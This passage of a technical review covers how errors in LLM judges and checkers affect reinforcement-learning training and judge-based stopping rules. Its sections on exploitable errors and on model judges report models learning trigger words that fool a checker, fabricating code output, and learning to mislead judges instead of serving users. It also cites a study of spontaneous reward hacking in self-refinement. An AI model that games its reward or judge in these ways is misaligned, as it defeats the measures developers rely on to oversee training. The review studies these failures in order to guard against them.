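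Both corrections assume random errors and leave each wrong verdict in place, so the model still takes some steps in the wrong direction. Hu and colleagues try to skip those steps. Their software applies an update when the judge's verdict looks reliable, sends doubtful cases to a second judge within a fixed budget, and otherwise makes no update. With Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K, it applied 41% of the proposed updates, and 7.0% of those went in the wrong direction, compared with about 9.6% expected if the same number of updates had been chosen at random.

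## Training experiments with systematic judge errors

The corrections for noisy rewards assume that a judge's mistakes are random and so average out over a training run. Mistakes caused by a wrong answer key do not average out, because a judge that follows the key rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one every time the question comes up.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the key lists that wrong answer as correct, the judge's TPR on the question is 0 and its FPR is 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. J is therefore −0.57, so the training equation predicts the model will get worse at this question.

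Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much incorrect answer keys harm training. They started with data from *Spurious Rewards*, the 2025 study by Shao and others that produced the random-reward results for Qwen models. Shao and others had also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers to mathematics problems as the key. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by up to 24 points, to within five points of the accuracy reached with correct keys.

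Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had not recognized the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used a rule checker and GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. This filter removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems.

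The filter may have missed some correct labels. If only 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would have about a 1% chance of containing eight or more correct ones. However, Zhu and Kang found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge in a final sample of 100. Any correct labels that remain would make the measured damage too small.

The model trained on the filtered labels scored lower than one trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (AIME and AMC are school mathematics competitions). Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. When given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

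Better training algorithms did not help much. Zhu and Kang tried five with half the labels wrong, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. One was the forward correction, which failed even when given the true share of wrong labels. This is expected, because the correction uses one average error rate for all questions, so on a question with a wrong key it still pushes the model away from the right answer and toward the wrong answer in the key.

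The same study also tested the effect of human mistakes in training data. The BIRD dataset pairs questions about databases with SQL queries that should retrieve the answers. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 training questions, found faults in 372 (62%) and corrected them, and a second person verified each correction. They trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separate set that had also been corrected. Training on the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

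This is stronger evidence than the mathematics result for what a developer would see in practice, because the errors were real and the models came from several families and had 32 to 685 billion parameters. Most experiments with noisy rewards use small Qwen models.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

Zhu and Kang's results weaken the claim that wrong labels train a model almost as well as correct ones. A model trained on truly wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. The gain that remains with wrong labels therefore probably comes from learning the expected format.

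However, the mislabeled data may not explain the whole change. If the loss grows steadily with the share of wrong labels, removing the 16.4% of labels that were correct should add only about 1.5 points. The loss grew from under five points to nine, so other differences between the two experiments probably contributed.

The results also do not explain why random rewards helped Qwen models. Zhu and Kang tested random labels, using an arbitrary whole number as the key to each problem, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Random labels differ from random rewards decided by a coin flip, which have a J of 0. A judge with a random key almost never accepts the right answer and occasionally accepts a wrong one, so its J is usually slightly negative.

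Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was finished. Besides clipping and leaked test problems, they describe a third proposed explanation for the gains, that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards.

### Why random flips and wrong keys give different results

Gupta and Joshi explain why wrong keys damage training even though models tolerate random flips. Random flips change from one visit to the next, so the correct signal outweighs them if they are in the minority, but a wrong key gives the wrong signal on every visit. When the key comes from the model's own mistakes, it also rewards an answer the model already tends to give.

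At high error rates, wrong keys can do less damage than random flips. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half the questions, J was 0 everywhere, so their model learned nothing. When half the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang's models lost only a few points, because the other half of the questions still had correct keys. Knowing that 50% of the rewards are wrong is therefore little help in predicting the outcome without also knowing how the errors are distributed.

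### Errors a model can learn to cause

An exploitable error is more dangerous than a wrong answer key because the same behavior can earn a reward on every question, whereas a wrong key rewards a particular answer to only one. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues compared the two main types of error, random and systematic, by adding errors to a perfect checker. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

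| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

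Systematic false rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its FNR began near 1. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, although it took longer. A model can't avoid the errors if a checker rejects all answers to a category of questions, so it gets no useful signal from that category.

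Systematic false acceptances stopped learning early or reversed it. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its FPR rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Some of the improvement at the plateaus may also reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic. Sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, compared with 64.3% after training.

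The two keywords had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. Keyword A appeared in answers with normal, mostly correct working. Keyword B led the model to write computer code and make up the output, because it could not run the code. Rewarding keyword B therefore taught the model to stop doing the arithmetic.

The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters. These experiments show that exploitable errors can cause a collapse, but not how common such errors are in real judges, because the researchers chose which errors to introduce.

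### Predicting which errors will spread

Egashira and colleagues used a trigger's *conditional advantage* to measure whether it tends to appear in good or bad answers. They scored a group of answers with the perfect checker, normalized the scores as GRPO does to get each answer's advantage, and averaged the advantages of the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

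They then trained 51 more models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Answers containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that was correlated with good answers spread even if it was fairly rare, because the model learned it along with the correct method. Accuracy then leveled off too early. A phrase that was correlated with bad answers usually disappeared if it was rare and caused a collapse if it was common. The phrases in the third and fourth rows have almost the same conditional advantage, but one run ended at 89% and the other at 2%.

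A lower initial FPR does not guarantee a better result either. A checker that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that allowed errors in both directions. But training with the one-sided checker led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

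### How a rare error takes over

Simple algebra shows why an error can spread from a low starting rate. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that contains a trigger and grades all other answers correctly. Let f be the share of answers with the trigger and p the accuracy of answers without it. Answers with the trigger earn an average reward of 1 and the others earn p, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the gap is

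(1 − p) / σ.

This is positive as long as the model makes any mistakes without the trigger, so training makes the trigger more common. If the model's tendency to use the trigger is a single adjustable preference, the reasoning behind the training equation gives

df/dt = η f²(1 − f)² (1 − p) / σ.

When f is small, it grows very slowly, and a trigger that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to spread. Once the trigger is common, it spreads quickly. Meanwhile, the model is learning the task, which raises p and reduces the benefit of the trigger. The outcome depends on whether the trigger becomes common before the model learns the task.

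The next table shows how the scores change as a harmful trigger spreads, assuming answers are right 50% of the time without the trigger and 5% of the time with it.

| Answers with the trigger | Training reward | True accuracy | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 55.0% | 45.5% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 27.5% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 95.0% | 9.5% | 0.06 |

The reward nearly doubles while the model loses most of its ability. J is positive throughout, because the judge accepts every correct answer and rejects at least some wrong ones. The rule that a positive J leads to improvement holds for random errors but fails here, because training can shift the model toward wrong answers that the judge accepts.

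A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. If the judge accepts triggered answers with probability r, and those answers are almost never right, using the trigger increases the model's expected reward only while its accuracy without the trigger is below r. This fits what Egashira and colleagues found when they made keyword B work less often. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the keyword, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

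### Training on model judges

Real judges make a mixture of random and systematic errors, and researchers usually don't know in advance which errors a model can exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, such as essay writing, that have no answer key. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each judge to train three language models for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference score the trained models' answers.

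The table compares the judges' agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers, adjusted for chance, with what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not shown the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
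| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

In every row, the training judge's own scores eventually came close to the maximum. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in the reference's scores but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either. Agreement on the fixed set did not predict which judges would prevent the fall, since the 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement than both 14B judges.

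The reference was also wrong in the last two rows, so the apparent success of reasoning judges there doesn't show that they produce better models. When Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that the model had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A stronger judge can therefore share the weaknesses of the judge used in training, so its approval can't be treated as a trusted label.

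Reasoning judges also require a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each model and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Judges that compared answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as judges that scored them one at a time.

Other training experiments suggest that more consistent judging helps. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps on real phones. In an early version of its training, a judge gave each run one overall verdict and could pass a run that met any one of several conditions. The developers replaced this with a list of conditions that all had to hold, each tied to a particular screen, and judged every run five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%.

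The developers attribute the 4.9-point gain to measuring the same goal more accurately, but they changed the strictness of the judging and the number of passes together, so either change could have produced it. Only the stricter conditions can be used without running five passes. The test has 150 tasks, so 4.9 points is about seven tasks, and much of the difference could be due to chance.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in training an image model that shows people wearing selected clothes. A judge that listed the errors in each image could find none in one image and 17 in a nearly identical one, and training on its counts soon made the image model worse. When the same judge counted errors internally and reported only a score for each aspect of the image, training improved steadily. The runs lasted only 60 steps, which may be too few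 for an exploitable error to spread.

### Judge accuracy and training value

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge is a better choice for training. They asked the same judges for verdicts in different ways and trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either a 3B or a 20B model as the judge.

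One experiment compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The 20B judge's ratings agreed with the trusted labels less often than its verdicts did in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties. If two answers satisfy the same criteria to different degrees, true-or-false verdicts give them the same reward, so GRPO cannot learn which is better.

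In the study's other comparisons, more accurate judging generally went with better training results. Judging all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the worse model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best training result in 12 of 16. However, most of the differences between trained models were only one or two points out of 100, and with the 3B judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. The trusted labels and the final scores also came from language models. The study is therefore evidence that a judge's accuracy only partly predicts its value for training.

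Studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey support this view. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above 92%, extra accuracy may add little. One judge was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker, but it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than the checker did.

### When reward and accuracy diverge

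In many of these experiments, the training reward was a misleading measure of progress. The table compares it with a more trusted measure. The last three rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Source of reward | Training reward | More trusted measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own wrong answers as the key | 149% higher than with correct keys | Accuracy peaked near step 200, then fell |
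| Model judges without reasoning | Approached the maximum | Reference judge's scores fell |
| Incomplete unit tests | Rose by an extra 8.37 points | Accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
| A model that scores reasoning steps | Rose | Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |
| The model's own majority answer | Rose | Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% |

Zhu and Kang's model earned about 2.5 times as much reward with wrong answer keys as with correct ones, because the wrong keys contained answers that it already tended to give. This result would especially mislead a developer who watches only the reward.

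A reward that has leveled off is also an unreliable sign of convergence. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximate answers, the reward remained near 100% while true accuracy stayed at 54% to 69%. The reward curve would look much the same if the model had mastered the task, so a developer can detect the problem only by checking some of the accepted answers against trusted labels.

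One successful training run doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed, even with the same judge. In one experiment in the survey, a judge with exploitable errors caused five of ten otherwise identical runs to collapse. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

Systematic errors do not always cause this kind of damage. The incomplete unit tests in the table raised the reward without reducing real ability. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps because those programs contained no obvious trick for the model to learn.

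### Remedies and their cost

Each of these remedies addresses a different source of error. The results for second judges and for retrained judges come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Effect | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the labels by hand | Faults in 62% of database questions | 5.7 to 12.1 points higher accuracy | Two people per question |
| Small second judge reviews rejections | False rejections by a rule checker | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher | 6% more time per step |
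| Rule checker combined with a model judge | False rejections by a rule checker | 2.3 points higher | 25.7% more training time |
| Retrain the judge on known false acceptances | Exploitable errors | Prevented all eight collapses | A search for the errors, then retraining |
| Trusted checker every 10 steps | Planted exploitable errors | Turned plateaus into delays, did not stop collapse | Trusted labels for 10% of steps |
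| Trusted checker every 2 steps | Planted exploitable errors | Prevented collapse | Trusted labels for 50% of steps |

Rechecking the labels is the best-supported remedy for wrong keys, and a developer can reuse the corrected data in later runs. A second judge can't fix a wrong key if it uses the same key. If it reviews only rejections, it also can't catch false acceptances, and it may add more. The reported results for the small second judge don't include its FPR.

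Retraining a judge on its known errors cut the average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42 in the runs that tested it. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, and a longer run or a different model might also produce such inputs. Combining several judges is another option, but Gupta and Joshi found no test in actual training of the newer methods for combining correlated judges.

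Egashira and colleagues' trusted checker was free because software could check the arithmetic. Their runs used 256 answers per step for 500 steps. Expert labels at that scale would be expensive, because experts would have to label 12,800 answers to cover every tenth step, or 64,000 to cover every second step.

The model usually kept producing the trigger even with these checks. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, which both checkers accepted. The faulty checker then accepted everything and gave no training signal, so nearly all the learning came from the trusted steps. This explains why occasional trusted labels can restart improvement in a run that has plateaued. When the trigger makes answers worse, the faulty steps undo what the model learns from the trusted steps, so the trusted steps have to be frequent enough to outweigh them.

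Choosing carefully which problems to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In one study in the survey, models trained on their own majority answers, with trusted labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

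## Experiments on stopping rules that rely on a judge

Revising an answer can make it worse, so a model that keeps revising needs a rule for when to stop. Training runs and debates between models need such rules too. Most of these rules track a score over several rounds, whereas some searches end at the first accepted answer. A wrong score can therefore make the process stop too early or too late.

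### Finding the best revision

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from a statistical analysis of yields in 28 Japanese fields. The model then revised the advice ten times. Before each revision, it wrote code for further analyses and received the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language-model judges scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. Both groups saw the versions in random order and did not know which came first.

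| Average score | Original | Best version | Tenth revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third revision) | 2.64 |
| Language-model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth revision) | 5.18 |

The judges scored the advice higher than the scientists did on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average, so the judges' scores are a poor measure of how good the advice was. But the judges' average scores peaked within one round of the scientists' scores on all seven criteria and overall.

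A rule that stops when scores begin to fall depends more on the order of the scores than on their level. Suppose experts would score four successive drafts 3.7, 4.3, 4.9 and 4.5. A judge that adds 1.8 points to every score gives 5.5, 6.1, 6.7 and 6.3, so both sets of scores peak at the third draft. But with the same judge, a rule that stops once a draft scores at least 4.8 would accept the first draft instead of the third.

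Random noise can change the order in which the judge ranks the drafts. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, this judge has a 20% chance of scoring the second draft below the first, which would end the loop two drafts early. It also has a 29% chance of scoring the fourth above the third, which would keep the loop going after quality has started to fall.

A bias that grows from round to round can also change how the versions rank. It is a form of differential error, where each revision counts as a new version. In the rice study, the judges' scores were 1.1 points too high on the original and 2.5 points too high on the last revision. The judges therefore rated the last revision above the original, while the scientists rated it well below.

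Individual judges varied widely in how well they matched the scientists. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the round where each judge's scores peaked with the round where the scientists' scores peaked, using eight series of scores, one for each criterion and one for the average. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was within one round of the scientists on seven of the eight series (87.5%). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, had also written the advice being judged, and it was within one round on only one series (12.5%), worse than picking rounds at random.

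The best judge's result is less impressive than it looks, because all eight series come from a single sequence of 11 versions and the best of 14 judges owes its rank partly to luck. Always stopping after the third revision, without a judge, would also have been within one round of an expert peak on seven of the eight series. Developers wouldn't know in advance to choose either that revision or that judge.

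Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest having experts score one pilot sequence, keeping the judges that find its peak, excluding judges related to the model that writes the drafts, and stopping when the best score no longer improves. The procedure is sensible, but they have not tested it on a second sequence.

The choice of criterion also affects when a rule stops. Both scientists and judges gave the advice rising scores for how well it considered costs until the seventh to ninth revision. The data contained no economic information, so the model had made up its economic reasoning. A rule based on this criterion would have continued long after the advice as a whole began to get worse.

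The judges in the rice study scored each version separately, but in practice a judge in a revision loop often sees the earlier drafts and feedback. An older experiment suggests that seeing them can distort its scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times, with the same model as author and judge. People also scored the essays, using the same rubric as the judge.

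With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while the human scores leveled off and then fell. Scores from a second copy of the judge, which saw only the current essay, stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. With GPT-4, the judge's scores drifted less, and people rated the later essays higher. Both models are now obsolete, so the size of the drift is mainly of historical interest. Scoring each draft in a fresh context is still a simple precaution.

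### Stopping when a revision is not worth its cost

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat stopping as a trade-off between quality and cost. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the loop for ten rounds on sample tasks and record the best score so far after each round.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the next draft's score from the best score so far.
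3. Choose a value β for a perfect score, and measure the cost c of one revision.
4. Use simulations to find the threshold score that gives the highest average value after costs.
5. On new tasks, stop as soon as the best score reaches the threshold.

They prove that a single threshold is optimal in every round, under two conditions. A better current draft must lead to an equally good or better next one, and the expected gain must shrink, or at least not grow, as the score rises. Their proof also implies that the threshold is the point where

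β × expected increase in the best score = c.

If a perfect score is worth ten cents and a revision costs half a cent, the loop should stop once another revision is expected to add less than 0.05 to the score.

Hammar and colleagues tested the rule with three models on 50 new programming tasks, using four values of β. In all 12 comparisons, the rule had a higher average value after costs than any fixed number of revisions from one to six, and a higher one than an adaptive rule that Sun and others had developed to stop a model's reasoning early.

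The score in these experiments came from running each program and measuring its correctness, speed and memory use. The result is therefore good evidence that the rule works when the score is accurate, but it does not show how the rule would perform with a language-model judge.

A judge with a constant bias would do little harm if the developer fitted the threshold to that judge's scores, because the bias would shift the scores and the threshold by the same amount. If the developer later switched to a stricter judge without refitting the threshold, every score could fall below it, and every loop would then run to its limit.

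Random noise does more harm, because the rule keeps the highest score so far. If every draft's true score is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 22% chance that at least one of 11 drafts reaches the threshold by luck.

### Stopping when drafts stop changing

Another approach is to stop when successive drafts mean nearly the same thing. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this with one model that writes answers and another that criticizes them. After each draft, the software checks four conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds:

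1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The meaning has changed very little for two rounds in a row. The software represents each draft as a list of numbers (an *embedding*) and requires a distance below 0.06 between successive drafts.
3. A judge's quality score is no higher than in the previous round.
4. The loop has reached six rounds.

The test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question once and applied every rule to the same drafts, so differences in the rules' results can't come from differences in the drafts. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which had an average quality score of 0.670.

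| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens used | Change in quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Change in meaning only | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four conditions | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval only | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Highest-scoring draft, chosen afterward | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The critic never approved a draft in time to end a loop, so its approval was useless as a stopping signal. The full rule stopped early but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it called the judge after every draft. None of the practical rules did significantly better than keeping the first draft, perhaps because the answers are short and need little revision.

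Under the full rule, the judge also seems to have ended the loop almost at random. If quality scores were random numbers, the third condition would end the loop after 2.5 to 2.7 rounds on average, depending on how often the second condition ended it first. The actual average was 2.4. A rule that stops at the first score that fails to rise is very sensitive to noise, because when quality stays flat, the loop has an even chance of stopping at the second draft.

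Shrivastava concludes from the last row of the table that a much better draft usually exists and that finding it is the main open problem. That may be true, but the 0.115 gain is weak evidence for it because the same eight-billion-parameter judge both chose the best draft and scored it. The highest of six noisy scores is usually an overestimate. If all six drafts were equally good, noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 would produce the whole gain. HotpotQA has exact answers, so a better test would have the judge choose a draft and then check that draft's answer against the answer key.

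### Ending a debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a *sequential probability ratio test* to decide when to end a debate. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method to reach decisions from as few observations as possible.

1. On calibration questions, a judge scores how closely the debaters agree, from 0 to 1. The developer estimates how often each score occurs when the final answer is correct, f₁(s), and when it is wrong, f₀(s).
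2. After each round of a new debate, the judge gives a score s, and the software adds ln[f₁(s) / f₀(s)] to a running total.
3. If the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, the debate ends with an answer. If it falls to −2.94, the debate ends without a consensus.
4. Otherwise the debate continues, for up to eight rounds.

In one of Morandi's simulated examples, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.70 adds 2.14, so the debate needs another round. The two limits are meant to give a 5% chance of each kind of wrong decision, provided that the estimated distributions are right and scores in different rounds are independent.

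Morandi tested the rule on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU. Three leading models debated, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the judge. Accuracy was measured against exact answers.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K model calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round and a vote | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
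| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K the rule usually stopped after one round, but on MMLU it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions. The judge's average score on the MMLU calibration questions was 0.93 when the final answer was correct and 0.95 when it was wrong, so its scores hardly changed the running total. The judge may have measured agreement accurately, but debaters on multiple-choice questions often agree on a wrong option, so agreement is a poor measure of whether the answer is correct.

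Morandi regards the MMLU result as a useful warning, since the calibration reveals before the full run that the judge's score carries no information. That is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But the rule saved calls only in comparison with a five-round debate that was no more accurate than a single vote. The calibration also used only 40 questions per benchmark, and at 99% accuracy, that many would be expected to produce less than one wrong answer from which to estimate f₀.

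Morandi also varied the judge's behavior in simulations. Changing the parameters of the score distributions by up to 25% shifted the average length of a debate by about half a round and the share of right decisions by at most half a percentage point. Even with these changes, the simulated judge separated good debates from bad ones, unlike the real judge on MMLU. Correlation between rounds had a larger effect, raising the rates of the two wrong decisions from under 2% to about 7% when it reached 0.6. A judge that gives high scores too readily would end debates too soon, and a strict one would prolong them.

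Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, instead check whether the judge's choice stays the same between rounds. If the debaters disagree after the first round, the judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each argument on eight qualities, such as logic and evidence, and picks the answer with the best average score. It does the same after the second round. If it picks the same answer both times, the debate ends with that answer. Otherwise, a majority vote decides.

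With three copies of a small model, Phi-4, this raised accuracy on MMLU to 67.2%, compared with 60.4% when the debate ended at the first majority. But the judge was much stronger than the debaters, so the gain may come from its own knowledge. On questions about legal contracts, a developer would have got more accurate answers by asking GPT-5-mini directly. It was right 83.4% of the time when it answered alone, while the debates it judged reached 64.8% accuracy with three Phi-4 models and 69.8% with three Llama 3.1 models.

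When a judge picks the same answer twice, that is also weak evidence that the answer is right, since a judge with a systematic error would repeat the error. Bilgin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no judge and stops when the debaters' votes are concentrated enough on a few answers. With seven Phi-4 debaters on the harder MMLU-Pro, this rule reached 45.0% accuracy with about 3,150 tokens per question, while the judge's rule reached 45.2% with about 4,550.

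In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a moderator model to decide when to stop a debate. The moderator reads each round and either continues the debate or ends it with a final answer. During training, it earned a reward for stopping if at least one debater had the correct answer, and for continuing if none did. It earned a further reward if its own final answer was correct.

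On 500 MMLU questions, with two Llama 3.1 models as debaters, training the moderator raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%. The gain came entirely from the moderator choosing better among the debaters' answers. After training, at least one debater gave the correct answer during the debate on 351 questions, down from 385, perhaps because the trained moderator stopped sooner. But the moderator chose a wrong answer on only 15 of those 351 questions, compared with 77 of the 385 before training. When Hu and colleagues used the trained moderator only to decide when to stop, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

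The training labels came from exact answers. If a judge with an FPR of 0.30 and independent errors supplied them instead, it would accept at least one answer in 51% of the rounds where both debaters were wrong. Training would then reward the moderator for stopping in about half of the rounds that should continue.

### Stopping a training run

In *overoptimization*, a model's true quality falls while its training reward continues to rise. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The rule is to evaluate each model at regular intervals with a measure other than the training reward, stop the job after two declines in a row and keep the best saved version.

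The researchers tested the rule in a simulation. It added random noise to every evaluation score, and they varied the amount. In 60% of the runs that trained on a reward model, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30 points. In the other 40%, it rose throughout.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stopped runs that were overoptimized | Overoptimized runs that the rule stopped | Healthy jobs that the rule stopped |
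| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

Noise can therefore make the rule stop a run too early or too late. Two scores in a row that are low by chance can end a run that isn't getting worse, and one score that is high by chance during a decline restarts the count, which delays the stop.

The last column probably understates the harm to healthy runs. A rule that stops every run that trains on a reward model stops only 64.5% of healthy jobs by the same measure, so the measure must also count jobs that don't train on one. Among healthy runs that do train on a reward model, the highest figure would be about 22%.

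The rule also reacts late even when scores are accurate, because it needs two evaluations that show a decline. It saved 24% of the planned computing time when evaluations took place after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% when they took place after every 30%. Requiring more declines reduces false alarms but adds to the delay, and a rule that required four in a row hardly ever stopped a run.

Zhang and colleagues assume that healthy runs keep improving to the end, but many real runs level off. If quality were flat, noise alone would produce two declines in a row among six evaluations 51% of the time. Stopping such runs does little harm, but it would make the rule look much less accurate at detecting overoptimization.

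A more serious gap is that the simulated noise is random and independent. A judge used for evaluation may share an exploitable error with the training reward, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Its scores may then never fall, in which case the rule will never stop the run.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) checked stopping decisions in actual training runs. The system designs rewards for agents in simple games and for a simulated robot arm. A language model writes ten reward programs, and the system trains agents with each one. At intervals, a judge compares pairs of images of the agents' behavior. Another model uses the results to decide whether to continue, rewrite the reward, abandon it or stop because the task is solved.

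The researchers audited all 11 stop decisions in their main experiments against the simulator's record of completed tasks. The system had trained five or ten agents with each reward, and a decision passed if at least 80% of them completed the task in at least half of their last 1,000 episodes. Ten decisions passed, and the other failed because only six of ten agents reached that success rate.

This is encouraging, but 11 decisions is a small sample, and the true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 59%. The standard is also lenient, because an agent that fails half the time can meet it. In one case that passed, eight agents succeeded 85% to 92% of the time and the other two only 11% to 12%. The judge had seen only an agent in the middle of the ranking, so it could not have noticed the two weak agents. The audit covers only decisions to stop, so it can't show whether the system could have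 stopped some runs earlier.

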